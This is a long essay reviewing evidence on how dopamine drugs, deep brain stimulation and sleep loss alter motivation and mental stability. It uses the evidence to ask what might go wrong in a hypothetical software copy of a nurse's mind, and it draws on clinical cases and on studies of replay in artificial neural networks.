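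A body also limits how hard a person works. In the formula τ = √(C/R), C is the effort penalty for hurrying. If the copy has no muscles to tire and C falls to a hundredth of its old value, her best time for every action falls to a tenth, even if no one raises her dopamine. Niv and colleagues point out that faster work can bring more reward, which raises dopamine and speeds up the work again. In an animal, the increasing effort eventually stops this cycle. Engineers could give the copy simulated fatigue for the same reason, but they would have to resist the temptation to remove it.

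The copy might still cancel out part of any increase in dopamine, for example by changing the number or sensitivity of its simulated receptors, unless the engineers kept adjusting the dose to hold the signal at a fixed strength. Nobody has held a person's dopamine signal fixed in this way over a period of years.

The volunteers were also unusually likely to cope with the drugs, because Crockett and colleagues accepted only people aged 18 to 35 with no history of psychiatric illness. Each drug was taken by 43 people, and a rare loss of contact with reality can easily go unseen in groups of that size. An afternoon is also too short to reveal problems like the compulsive gambling that some people with Parkinson's disease develop on dopamine drugs.

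## Clinical cases in which the reward system goes wrong

Parkinson's disease gradually kills the neurons that supply the striatum with dopamine, making people slow, stiff and shaky. Doctors treat it with levodopa or with dopamine agonists, drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors. Patients may take these drugs for years, so their experience is closer to that of the nurse's copy than the experience of people in an afternoon-long trial is.

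In 2005, M. Leann Dodd and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic described eleven patients with Parkinson's disease who had recently become pathological gamblers. All eleven were taking an agonist, and seven had started gambling within three months of starting the drug or increasing the dose. Some other patients on agonists shop compulsively, binge on food or can't stop pursuing sex. Doctors call these problems impulse control disorders.

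### How many patients develop new urges

In the DOMINION study (2010), Daniel Weintraub and colleagues interviewed 3,090 medicated patients in the United States and Canada. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, they chose patients at random from those with clinic appointments, so the sample wasn't limited to people who had complained. The study, which a drug manufacturer supported, found that 13.6 per cent of patients had at least one impulse control disorder. The table combines the published totals with early figures from MDedge's *Parkinson's Tx May Raise Risk of Impulse Control*.

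| Disorder | Patients on an agonist | Patients not on an agonist |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 17.1% | 6.9% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |

If agonists cause the whole difference, they produce about ten extra cases in every hundred patients. But a survey taken at one point in time can't prove that they cause it. Doctors may prefer agonists for younger patients, who have more of these disorders anyway. Doctors may also have taken some patients off agonists because of gambling, which would make the drugs look safer than they are.

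Studies that follow patients over time avoid some of these problems. In one described by the American Academy of Neurology, Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues followed 411 recently diagnosed people for about three years on average. They estimated that about half of those who had ever taken an agonist would develop a disorder within five years, compared with about one in eight of the others. The estimate for agonist users is far higher than the DOMINION figure, partly because it counts everyone who develops a disorder over five years, including those who recover.

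The risk also varies with personal history and surroundings. In DOMINION, people with a family history of gambling problems had 2.21 times the odds of a disorder, according to MDedge, and unmarried people had 1.47 times the odds. Smokers and people living in the United States rather than Canada also had higher rates. Men and women had similar rates overall, but men were more prone to compulsive sexual behaviour and women to compulsive buying and binge eating. The drug seems to strengthen desire without determining what the person desires. If raising dopamine in the nurse's copy had the same effect, the engineers would have trouble predicting what the copy would come to want.

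### Why an agonist might make losing bets attractive

The common agonists act more strongly than levodopa on the D3 dopamine receptor, which is concentrated in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward. Early Parkinson's disease damages the dorsal striatum, which is more involved in movement, and leaves the ventral part relatively intact. A dose large enough to restore movement may therefore overstimulate the reward system.

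Another explanation is that agonists interfere with learning from losses. An agonist stays on the receptors for hours and stimulates them whether or not the neurons are firing, so it may mask the dips in dopamine that follow a disappointment. Levodopa should interfere less, because the surviving neurons can release the dopamine made from it in a pattern closer to normal. This would fit the DOMINION results, in which 7 per cent of patients taking only levodopa had a disorder, compared with 14 per cent of those taking an agonist without levodopa.

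A small change to the learning rule shows how this could make someone a gambler. Let the value of a bet rise by α₊δ after a good surprise and fall by α₋|δ| after a bad one. If the bet wins £1 four times in ten and loses £1 six times in ten, its learned value V settles on average where the rises and falls balance:

0.4 × α₊ × (1 − V) = 0.6 × α₋ × (1 + V)

With equal learning rates, V is −£0.20, the true average loss. If the drug halves α₋, V settles at about +£0.14, so the bet feels worth making even though the gambler still notices each loss and may know the odds.

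Some evidence supports this account. Untreated patients learn from punishment as well as healthy people do but learn less well from reward, and agonists reverse that pattern. In a brain-scanning study, patients with impulse control disorders learned faster from gains when they took an agonist. But preliminary evidence suggests that skin patches and other long-acting forms may be safer. If hiding the dips were the whole explanation, a patch should be especially risky, because it delivers an agonist all day. The timing of the dose or the mix of receptors probably matters too.

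### Separating the drug from the disease

Parkinson's disease alters the reward system even without treatment, so the disease alone might cause the urges. Weintraub, Papay and Siderowf tested this in *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* (2013) by comparing healthy people with newly diagnosed patients who had not yet started treatment. The patients were no more likely than the healthy people to have symptoms of impulse control disorders.

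Parkinson's disease might still make people vulnerable to dopamine agonists. Martins, Faria and colleagues (2021), in *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists*, note that doctors also prescribe agonists for restless legs syndrome, which gives people an uncomfortable urge to move their legs, and for prolactinomas, usually benign tumours of the pituitary gland. Neither condition destroys dopamine neurons as Parkinson's does.

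These patients can develop the same urges, so the urges don't require a brain with Parkinson's disease. In 2010, Jeffrey Cornelius and colleagues found impulse control disorders in 17 per cent of 100 people who took dopamine drugs for restless legs. Irina Bancos and colleagues (2014) compared people taking agonists for prolactinomas with people with another kind of pituitary tumour who did not take them. About 28 per cent of the men on agonists had a disorder, compared with 4 per cent of the other men. The overall difference between the groups could have been due to chance, so the result for men needs replication.

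### Craving the medicine

In dopamine dysregulation syndrome, patients become addicted to their Parkinson's medication, usually levodopa or a fast-acting dopamine agonist. They take more than they need to control their movements, even when the excess makes them writhe uncontrollably. Some hoard pills or visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. The diagnostic criteria in *Impact of Impulse Control Disorders on Sleep-Wake Regulation in Parkinson's Disease* include fights, lost friends and legal trouble.

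According to *Dopamine Dysregulation Syndrome and Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus*, these patients say the extra doses prevent the anxiety, low mood and fear that come on as the medicine wears off. That explanation is reasonable, but Robinson and Berridge point out that the craving can continue, and even intensify, just after a dose, when any withdrawal should be ending. They add that these patients want the medicine more than other patients do, but don't necessarily like it more.

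Using brain scans, Andrew Evans and colleagues (2006) found that levodopa released more dopamine in the ventral striatum of patients with the syndrome than in other patients. The amount released was related to how much people wanted the drug but not to how much they liked it. The study was small, but its results agree with the experiments that separated wanting from liking in rats.

It's hard to know how common the syndrome is. *Impulsive and Compulsive Behaviors in Parkinson's Disease* reports 15 cases among 364 patients at a British clinic and 7 among 202 at an Italian one, or about 4 per cent overall. The true rate could be lower if specialist clinics attract the most difficult cases, or higher if embarrassed patients hide their overuse.

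### Losing the drive to act

Damage to the same circuits can have the opposite effect. Laplane (2001) describes patients with auto-activation deficit, which can follow injury to the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum. Left alone, such a patient may sit for hours without doing anything or thinking about much, but can often respond normally if someone asks a question or suggests a task.

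These patients seem emotionally flat, but they can judge their own situation correctly. They admit that they have become a burden to their families, yet the thought doesn't move them to act. Some develop repetitive habits. One amateur artist kept painting the same kinds of subject, such as castles and ruins, for weeks.

Such a person would do well on a test of contact with reality and might show no inner conflict. She might say sincerely that she loves her sister, but never call her unless someone prompted her to. An interview could miss this problem.

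The engineers could cause a milder version of this problem by trying to fix the opposite one, compulsive urges. When patients with impulse control disorders stopped taking agonists after brain surgery, their urges improved but their apathy grew worse. Some other patients who come off agonists have panic attacks, depression and cravings for the drug. If the copy started gambling, reducing her dopamine might make her lose interest in other things as well as gambling.

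### Electrodes and self-stimulation

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats press a lever that delivered a brief current. One rat pressed it about 7,500 times in twelve hours. *Brain stimulation and reward* (1979), a review of the next 25 years of research, reports that animals sometimes stimulate themselves to the point of exhaustion. Animals will stimulate many parts of the brain this way, especially those rich in neuromodulators such as dopamine and noradrenaline.

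Pressing a lever shows only that a rat wants the current, although researchers called these places "pleasure centres". People can describe what they feel, and the psychiatrist Robert Heath let two patients stimulate their own brains. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) reports that people will press a button rapidly for reasons other than pleasure. The button one man pressed most made him feel he was about to recall a memory. He kept pressing it to try to bring the memory back, but he never quite could, and this frustrated him.

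*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who compulsively used an electrode implanted in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Doctors had implanted it to treat chronic pain, but it also produced erotic sensations. According to the case report, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at her worst she used the stimulator all day, neglected her family and stopped washing. She developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to try to make it stronger.

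Unlike the man with the elusive memory, she got some pleasure from the stimulation, at least at first. But in the last two years the compulsion brought frequent anxiety attacks and a feeling of being detached from herself. At times she begged others to keep the stimulator away from her, but each time she soon demanded it back.

A very small change in where the brain is stimulated can alter a person's mood. In 1999, Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues described a 65-year-old woman who was receiving deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver a constant series of pulses, for Parkinson's disease. When they stimulated a point 2 millimetres below the one that relieved her symptoms, she became deeply sad and said she no longer wanted to live. The feeling disappeared within about two minutes after they switched off the current. She was the only one of the twenty patients the team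 had treated successfully to react this way, so her case doesn't show a typical effect of stimulation.

### Do patients approve of their new desires?

For the endorsement test, the closest evidence of how an earlier self would judge the change comes from patients who have recovered. Didier Jambart, a French father of two, began gambling and seeking sex compulsively while taking the dopamine agonist ropinirole for Parkinson's disease, and he lost the family's savings. The behaviour ended after he stopped taking the drug, and in 2012 a court awarded him nearly €200,000 from its manufacturer. He evidently did not welcome the gambling as something he had discovered about himself.

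Court cases are a biased sample, since people who like their new desires have no reason to sue. In 2014, Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a 59-year-old man treated with brain electrodes for obsessive-compulsive disorder. A few months after the stimulation began, he heard a Johnny Cash song on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's music and stopped listening to anything else. Whenever the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites. He was happy with the change, and it's hard to see why his earlier self would have objected.

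A patient's own view can be unreliable while the change lasts. MDedge reports that the neurologist Howard Weiss found current or past impulse control disorders in 23 of 165 patients, and that patients tended to deny or minimise them. Embarrassment explains some of this, but patients may also not notice what has changed. In *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation*, patients and their families rated the patient's personality similarly before surgery. Afterwards, families rated apathy and disinhibition at nearly 5 each, where higher is worse, while patients rated themselves 1.3 on each.

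The families aren't necessarily right. *Losing Meaning* describes patients who insist they haven't changed at all, and others who say stimulation has restored the energetic person they were before the illness. A husband who has spent ten years with a quiet, dependent wife may see her recovery as a change of personality. The nurse's engineers could settle such a dispute by comparing her with her stored original, but these patients have only memories to compare with.

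### Choosing mania in order to move

Albert Leentjens and colleagues describe a harder case in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). A 62-year-old man had received deep brain stimulation for severe Parkinson's disease. Three years later the stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, believed he was a great man and ran up serious debts. Mood stabilisers didn't help. When the doctors adjusted the current, his judgement returned, but he could no longer get out of bed. They couldn't find a setting between the two states.

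He therefore had to choose between a nursing home, where he would be sane but immobile, and a psychiatric ward, where he could move but would be manic. The doctors judged him competent to decide while the stimulator was off, and he chose the ward. They had him legally committed at his request.

He probably didn't want the debts or the delusions that came with mania, but he accepted them so that he could move. Asking him for a yes or no to the whole arrangement, including the desires he would have while manic, would have hidden this. Engineers who ask the nurse to approve a change should ask about each expected effect separately, even if they can't yet produce one without the others.

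*On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) argues that doctors should use the reversibility of stimulation to learn what a patient authentically prefers. It distinguishes between effects on whether the patient can decide at all and effects on which option the patient chooses. Switching the stimulation off may help with both. But the Dutch patient made his decision with stimulation off, when he was unable to leave his bed, and that may have distorted his choice as much as mania would have. The nurse's unaltered copy would be a better judge, because she is well.

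### Does brain stimulation change personality?

Many ethicists have inferred from cases like this one that deep brain stimulation threatens patients' identities. Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues (2018) reviewed more than 1,535 articles, found few original studies of patients, and concluded that the ethical discussion had become speculative and had grown much faster than the evidence. They later added that claims about threats to identity could harm people by frightening them away from a useful treatment.

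The imbalance has lasted. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a 2025 review of the ethical literature, included 77 publications, of which 65 were reviews or opinion pieces and only 2 contained new quantitative data.

In *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) reviewed the existing studies and found very little evidence of change in general traits such as extraversion, neuroticism or cooperativeness. Patients more consistently reported progress towards their own goals in work, leisure and relationships. But most of the studies were small, and only one was a randomised trial.

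Small studies can easily miss a severe change in a minority of patients. Suppose one patient in ten becomes 15 points more impulsive on some scale and the rest don't change. The average rises by only 1.5 points. If people's scores typically vary by 10 points from one test to the next, chance alone would shift the average of 30 patients by about 1.8 points, so a study of that size would probably miss the change.

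Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, suggest that the larger trials Gilbert wants might not be able to show whether stimulation changes personality directly. A patient who can walk again may go out more and become more confident, and she will usually take less dopamine medication too. Any of these could change how she behaves.

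Of these, the reduction in medication may matter most for motives. In the EARLYSTIM trial, researchers randomly assigned 251 patients to medication alone or medication plus stimulation and followed them for two years. Lhommée, Lars and colleagues (*EARLYSTIM*, 2016) report that behaviours linked to too much dopamine could improve with stimulation but tended to worsen on medication alone. Doctors started antipsychotic drugs in nine patients on medication alone and in one with a stimulator. For the average patient, an electrode that allows a lower drug dose may therefore protect ordinary motives.

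*A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* comes unusually close to the endorsement test, because it measured change against the values patients held before surgery. It followed 49 patients and their care partners, who rated the characteristics that each patient most feared losing. Both groups gave higher ratings after surgery, meaning that the patients showed more of the traits they valued. The main result had no untreated comparison group, and patients may have given higher ratings because they wanted to believe the surgery was worthwhile. But the result counts against the idea that stimulation usually turns people into someone they would have rejected.

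### Who is vulnerable, and for how long

These cases show that a narrow change in the reward system can greatly alter what a person pursues without broadly impairing their thinking. Some patients with impulse control disorders do worse on tests of working memory and planning, but many can still hold a conversation, explain the odds at roulette and hide their gambling losses from a spouse. An engineer who tested only the copy's intelligence could easily miss a similar change in its motivation.

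However, about 83 per cent of the DOMINION patients on agonists had no impulse control disorder when researchers interviewed them. Genes seem to explain part of the difference between patients, since one study of newly treated patients estimated that these behaviours were 57 per cent heritable. Copies of the nurse might therefore all be resistant or all vulnerable. The urges can also take a long time to appear. In one study, 39 per cent of patients who started without a disorder developed one within four years of agonist treatment, half of them after more than 23 months.

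It's also unclear how well patients represent a healthy mind. Parkinson's disease damages the circuits that the drugs act on. A healthy brain might adjust to extra dopamine better, or it might do worse because it has no shortage for the drug to correct. The restless legs and prolactinoma patients suggest that a healthy brain wouldn't necessarily be safe, though their doses are often lower.

The urges often go away when patients stop taking the drug, but Corvol and colleagues found that they faded gradually, possibly because patients had learned to value gambling while on the drug and had to unlearn this. In the betting example, restoring the normal response to losses would bring the bet's value back down from +£0.14 to −£0.20, but only if the gambler kept betting. If she stopped at once, she would avoid further losses, but the bet might still look attractive the next time she passed a casino.

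## What happens to people, animals and simulated networks without sleep

The engineers also removed the copy's need for sleep. They could have worked out what sleep does for a brain and had the software do it another way, or they could have just switched off sleepiness. People who stay awake for days are the best guide to what might go wrong in the second case.

### Days without sleep

Ethical rules now stop researchers from keeping volunteers awake for more than about two days. *Severe Sleep Deprivation Causes Hallucinations and a Gradual Progression Toward Psychosis* (Waters, Chiu and colleagues, 2018) therefore reviews 21 older studies, in which 760 healthy people stayed awake for one to eleven nights. The symptoms appeared in much the same order each time.

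| Time awake | Typical changes |
|---|---|
| 24 to 48 hours | Anxiety, irritability, objects that seem to move or change size, a feeling of detachment |
| 48 to 90 hours | Complex hallucinations and jumbled thinking |
| After 72 hours | Delusions |
| From the fifth day | A state that resembles acute psychosis |

At first people doubted their hallucinations. As the hallucinations continued, people began to accept them as real, and some then developed delusions. One man became convinced that the other volunteers were plotting to stab him with a penknife. The loss of doubt matters more than the hallucinations for the test of contact with reality, because someone who sees a spider but suspects it isn't there is still weighing the evidence.

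It's unclear how many people would react this way. Only 11 per cent of 350 soldiers had perceptual changes in 112 hours without sleep, but all 27 students in another study had them within 100 hours. The older experiments rarely used standard questionnaires, and stress may have caused some of the symptoms. Most people recovered after they slept, though a few remained confused, manic or deluded for days or weeks. At least two of them had a history of mental illness.

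### Randy Gardner's eleven days

In December 1963 Randy Gardner, a 17-year-old in San Diego, began staying awake for a science fair project. Two friends watched him constantly, he took no stimulants, and he lasted 264 hours. Textbooks often present him as almost unharmed. Near the end, he won at pinball against William Dement, a sleep researcher who helped keep him awake.

Psychiatric Times' *Sleep Deprivation, Psychosis and Mental Efficiency* (1998) calls this account folklore and cites the notes of John Ross, the Navy doctor who examined Gardner. On the fourth day, Gardner mistook a street sign for a person and briefly believed he was a great football player. By the ninth, he often left sentences unfinished, and in the last two days he suspected a radio host of trying to make him look foolish. When Ross asked him to count down from 100 by sevens, he stopped at 65 because he had forgotten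 what he was doing. Gardner told Michigan Public (2024) that he had no physical problems, "but the mental part is what went downhill".

The article leaves out Ross's own conclusion, in *Neurological Findings After Prolonged Sleep Deprivation*, that Gardner was alert and oriented in the last two days and never lost contact with reality to the extent that other sleep-deprived people had. Gulevich, Dement and Johnson (1965), in *Psychiatric and EEG Observations on a Case of Prolonged (264 Hours) Wakefulness*, also found that he didn't become psychotic. The dispute is mostly about whether a few brief delusions and a suspicion count as psychosis.

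The New York disc jockey Peter Tripp fared much worse. After about 200 hours awake, he mistook a doctor for an undertaker who had come to bury him alive, and fled down the corridor half-dressed. But Tripp had taken drugs to stay awake. Ross also noted that four of the five people in earlier reports of staying awake this long had prior psychiatric or neurological problems, so the worst cases may not be typical. Gillin, in *How Long Can Humans Stay Awake?*, mentions several normal volunteers who stayed awake for eight to ten days without serious psychiatric problems, although their concentration, motivation and perception declined.

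Gardner kept to his goal surprisingly well. He set out to beat a record of 260 hours awake and stopped only when he had beaten it. But staying awake was his only goal, and two friends helped him keep to it.

### Mood, reward and helping others

Shorter experiments are better controlled and more informative about everyday motives. *Sleep loss and emotion* (Palmer, Bower and colleagues, 2024) combined 154 experiments, with 5,717 participants in total. Every form of sleep loss it examined reduced positive feelings, by 0.27 to 1.14 standard deviations, and increased anxiety by about 0.6. *The new science of sleep* similarly reports that lack of sleep dulls good moods more than it worsens bad ones. Volunteers know whether they have slept, so their expectations may explain part of these effects.

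Findings conflict on how sleep loss affects risk-taking and the brain's response to reward. *The Mind After Midnight* links sleep loss to riskier decisions. In *Neuroimaging of Sleep and Sleep Disorders*, Landtblom describes a scanning study in which part of the ventral striatum became more active when sleepless people chose a risky option, perhaps because they expected to win. But *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* includes a study of 56 people who took no more risks after a sleepless night, and whose brains responded less to both wins and losses. In *Human risk taking and metabolic state*, a night without sleep made choices slightly more random but no riskier. People may keep their preferences but follow them less reliably, which resembles the effect of escitalopram on learning.

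Sleep loss also seems to affect the control of emotion more than emotion itself. In *Total sleep deprivation reduces top-down regulation of emotion*, Stenson, Kurinec and colleagues (2021) kept 40 adults awake and let 20 others sleep. The sleepless group were worse at deliberately managing their emotions, but their basic processing of emotional material hadn't changed. If the copy reacted the same way, she might have the nurse's usual flashes of anger at the landlord but act on more of them.

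Sleep loss can also make people less willing to help others. In *Sleep loss leads to the withdrawal of human helping*, Ben Simon, Vallat and colleagues (2022) asked 23 people how willing they were to help, once after a normal night and once after a sleepless one. Sleep loss lowered the average score from 3.88 to 3.59, and willingness fell in 78 per cent of participants. It fell towards both friends and strangers, and changes in mood or effort didn't explain the drop. The researchers also analysed more than three million charitable donations. The amounts fell by about 10 per cent in the week when American clocks went forward, but not in Arizona and Hawaii, which don't change their clocks. The laboratory study relied on what people said they would do, and the donation analysis assumed that people lost sleep when the clocks changed, but the two methods have different weaknesses and their results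 agree.

Lack of sleep can also raise drive. A sleepless night relieves depression in roughly half of patients, usually only until they next sleep, and it can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder. In 2023 Mingzheng Wu and colleagues found that brief sleep loss made mice more active and aggressive, and that dopamine signals in several brain regions contributed. The engineers also raised the copy's dopamine, so the lack of sleep and the extra dopamine might reinforce each other.

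### Why sleepless animals die

Some early experimenters kept animals awake until they died. PsyPost's *The six strangest sleep studies ever performed* describes how the Russian physician Maria Manaseina did this to puppies in 1894 by handling them and making them walk. The first four died after 96 to 143 hours, but exhaustion or stress could have killed them.

In the 1980s Allan Rechtschaffen and colleagues at the University of Chicago found a way to separate the effects of sleep loss from those of exercise. They put two rats on a disc above shallow water, with a wall between them. Whenever one particular rat began to fall asleep, the disc turned, and both had to walk to stay dry. Its partner walked just as far but could sleep while the first rat was awake. In a series published in 1989, all ten sleep-deprived rats died, or came so close that the researchers killed them, after 11 to 32 days,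 while their partners survived. The sleep-deprived rats had eaten more than usual but lost weight, and towards the end they couldn't keep warm.

The team found no damage that explained the deaths. Carol Everson later found bacteria in the blood of sleepless rats, but in another experiment rats still declined after antibiotics cleared the bacteria. In 2020 Alexandra Vaccaro and colleagues found that reactive oxygen compounds, which damage cells, built up in the guts of sleepless flies and mice. Flies that received antioxidants lived about as long as normal flies, despite sleeping very little. In 2023 Di Sang and colleagues reported that prolonged sleep loss caused a severe inflammatory reaction in mice, which began when a substance called prostaglandin D2 left the brain.

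The copy has no gut or immune system, so she couldn't die in either of these ways. But the flies' normal lifespan isn't evidence that their minds were normal, and their brains may still have benefited from the sleep they missed.

Fatal familial insomnia is poor evidence about what happens to healthy brains that go without sleep. Patients with this rare inherited disease gradually lose the ability to sleep, become confused and die, often within two years. But the disease produces misfolded proteins called prions, which kill neurons, especially in the thalamus. That damage could cause the confusion and the deaths as well as the insomnia.

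### Waste and energy

If sleep only cleaned and repaired living cells, a computer would not need it. One theory is that sleep clears waste from the brain. In 2013 Lulu Xie and colleagues reported that the spaces between cells in a mouse's brain grew by about 60 per cent during sleep, and that waste cleared faster. In 2024 a team led by Nicholas Franks found that a dye cleared more slowly from the brains of sleeping mice than from those of waking mice. Researchers on each side still dispute the other's methods.

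Zinong Yang, Laura Lewis and colleagues found in a 2025 study that when sleep-deprived volunteers had a lapse of attention, fluid flowed out of their brains in waves that normally occur in sleep. This suggests that tired people's attention may lapse because their brains have missed the waste removal that happens during sleep. The copy would not have this problem unless the engineers chose to simulate the waste.

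Another theory links the need for sleep to how cells produce energy. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy, pass electrons along a chain of proteins to oxygen. In *Mitochondrial origins of the pressure to sleep*, Sarnataro, Velasco and colleagues (2025) studied about two dozen neurons that put fruit flies to sleep. While a fly is awake, these neurons are fairly inactive and use little energy, so more electrons enter the chain than the cell needs. Some leak out and form compounds that damage the cell's membranes. The neurons respond to the products of that damage by becoming more active, which puts the fly to sleep.

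The team tested this by changing the balance of electrons in those neurons. Giving the surplus electrons a harmless way out reduced the pressure to sleep. Making the mitochondria waste energy, which uses more electrons, made the flies sleep less. Powering the mitochondria with light left more electrons unused, and the flies slept more. Sarnataro and colleagues conclude that sleep may be an unavoidable consequence of using oxygen to produce energy.

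If they are right about the whole of sleep, the copy can safely stop sleeping. But their experiments mainly explain how a fly's brain measures its need for sleep. *Neurobiology of mitochondrial dynamics in sleep* notes that altering the same mitochondrial machinery in another group of fly neurons had no detectable effect on behaviour. The fly may use electron leakage as a convenient signal that it needs sleep, even though sleep also does other jobs. If so, engineers who delete the signal would leave the copy feeling alert while those jobs went undone.

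### Replaying memories

Sleep may help the cortex store new memories without overwriting old ones. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found that neurons that had fired together while rats explored a place tended to fire together again when the rats slept. This replay may help protect the old memories, but it also happens in quiet moments while an animal is awake, so the protection may not always require sleep.

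Artificial networks without replay often suffer from catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task destroys what they learned before. Under the simple learning rule for attachments, the same fault could change what a mind cares about.

Suppose the copy's warmth towards her sister depends on two ideas, "has a loud laugh" and "phones on Sundays". Each is connected to the feeling of warmth with a strength of 0.5, so thinking of her sister produces a warmth of 1. The copy then gets to know a colleague who has the same laugh but for whom she feels no warmth. Repeated meetings with him weaken the connection from the laugh to 0, so thinking of her sister now produces only half as much warmth, although her sister did nothing to cause the change. If memories of her sister replay between those meetings, the connection from the laugh still falls to 0, but the one from the Sunday calls rises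 to 1. The copy then feels no warmth towards the colleague and is as fond of her sister as before.

Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, gave networks a sleep-like phase after each new task. During this phase, they fed the network random noise instead of training data. The noise activated patterns that earlier training had left in the connections, and the network strengthened connections between units that were active together. This partly restored performance on tasks that the network had apparently forgotten, so the old knowledge must have survived in a weakened form. Networks that practised all the tasks together still did better.

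Models closer to real neurons give similar results. *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* proposes that sleep changes connections so that competing memories interfere less. *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks* used networks that communicate in brief pulses, as neurons do. Periods of sleep during training on a new task led to connections that worked for both the old task and the new one.

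The copy would therefore probably need some form of replay if she kept learning. Engineers could avoid this by freezing her connections, but then she would form no lasting memories and could never get to know anyone new.

### Turning the connections down

Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli argue that sleep solves a different problem. In their view, learning during the day strengthens more connections than it weakens. Stronger connections use more energy and space, and they also leave less room for further learning, so the brain weakens them again overnight. If every connection grew by 2 per cent a day with nothing to reduce it, then after a year each would be

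1.02³⁶⁵ ≈ 1,400

times as strong. Dividing them all by 1.02 each night would prevent this without changing their relative strengths, so the memories they store could survive.

In 2017 Luisa de Vivo, Tononi, Cirelli and colleagues measured nearly 7,000 synapses in the cortex of mice. The area of contact between neurons was about 18 per cent smaller after sleep than after time awake. The largest synapses, roughly a fifth of the total, didn't seem to shrink, which might spare the best-established memories.

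Critics such as Marcos Frank reply that sleep strengthens some connections too. In 2014 Guang Yang and colleagues found that sleep helped mice form new connections after learning to balance on a rotating rod. A 2024 study of zebrafish by Anya Suppermpool and colleagues suggests that the theory holds under some conditions. Neurons gained synapses during waking and lost them during sleep, but the loss occurred mainly when the need for sleep was high, and some types of neuron did not follow the pattern.

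A computer can store very large numbers, so the copy would not run out of space or energy for strong connections. But her neurons would respond to weaker and weaker signals, and eventually they would fire without any signal.

### A network that saw patterns in noise

In 2020, Yijing Watkins and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied a spiking network that learned from unlabeled images. Each neuron came to respond to one small pattern. As learning continued, the neurons' connections grew so strong that random noise could make them fire.

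A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose noise gives a neuron an input that varies around zero with a standard deviation of σW, where σ is the strength of the noise and W is the overall strength of the neuron's connections. The neuron fires when its input exceeds a threshold θ, so the chance that noise sets it off depends on

θ / (σW)

If this ratio is 4, the chance at any moment is about 3 in 100,000. If learning doubles W, the ratio falls to 2 and the chance rises to about 2 in 100, roughly 700 times higher.

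The Los Alamos team tried several kinds of noise as a remedy. Noise that rose and fell in slow waves, rather like the brain's activity in deep sleep, worked best. When a neuron fired during this noise, it was responding to a pattern that wasn't there, so the learning rule weakened its connections. Eventually the neurons stopped firing in response to noise. Watkins and colleagues suggest that deep sleep may likewise stop neurons in the cortex from "hallucinating" their patterns.

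The resemblance between this instability and the spiders that Tripp saw on the third or fourth day may be a coincidence. The network had no beliefs, drives or goals, and a neuron firing by mistake is very different from a delusion. People's hallucinations also appear within days and mostly disappear after a good sleep. Still, no other experiment comes as close to the copy's situation, because this brainlike system ran in software, with no waste to clear and no cells to repair, and became unstable anyway.

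Programmers can also fix this fault without putting the network to sleep. Garrett Kenyon, a member of the team, pointed out that most artificial networks avoid it because their programmers can adjust the strength of the whole network in a single calculation. Biological neurons can't do this, since each has access only to the signals that reach it. The engineers could make this adjustment in the copy, but they would be adding a process that the nurse's brain never had.

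### Short sleepers, dolphins and penguins

The amount and timing of sleep vary naturally. In 2009 Ying-Hui Fu's group described a mother and daughter with a rare gene variant who slept about six and a quarter hours a night, while relatives without it slept about eight. The mother and daughter seemed unharmed. The group has since reported other variants, including one in the gene *SIK3* in 2025 that shortened sleep in mice by about half an hour.

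These genes may matter less than the family studies suggest. In 2022 Michael Weedon and colleagues searched for carriers of several of the variants among more than 190,000 people and found that the carriers slept about as long as everyone else. Even the mother and daughter slept for a quarter of their lives.

Some animals can also sleep with one half of the brain at a time. A dolphin, which has to surface to breathe, sleeps deeply in one hemisphere while the other stays awake. In 2012 Brian Branstetter and colleagues had two dolphins detect targets by echolocation continuously, day and night. One carried on for 15 days with no clear decline in performance. Its hemispheres presumably took turns sleeping while it kept doing the task.

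Fur seals sleep with both brain hemispheres at once on land, but mostly with one at a time in the water. At sea they go for days or weeks with almost no REM sleep, the stage in which people have their most vivid dreams, and they hardly make up for it afterwards. By contrast, Gulevich and colleagues recorded a marked increase in Gardner's REM sleep once he went to bed. Chinstrap penguins guarding their nests take more than 10,000 naps a day, each about four seconds long, for a total of around eleven hours.

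The length of sleep, its timing and the share of the brain that sleeps at once can all change. But no well-studied mammal or bird gives up sleep altogether, even when staying awake would be safer. All these animals have both cells to repair and memories to keep, so the fact that they still sleep doesn't show which of the two requires sleep.

### Other ways to do the same work

The nurse's copy could sleep one hemisphere at a time, as dolphins do, but her brain isn't adapted to this, and each hemisphere would miss what happened to her while it slept. Engineers might do better to replay her memories in the background while she is awake. *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias, 2020) describes networks that generate approximate memories of old tasks and train on them alongside new tasks, without a separate sleep phase.

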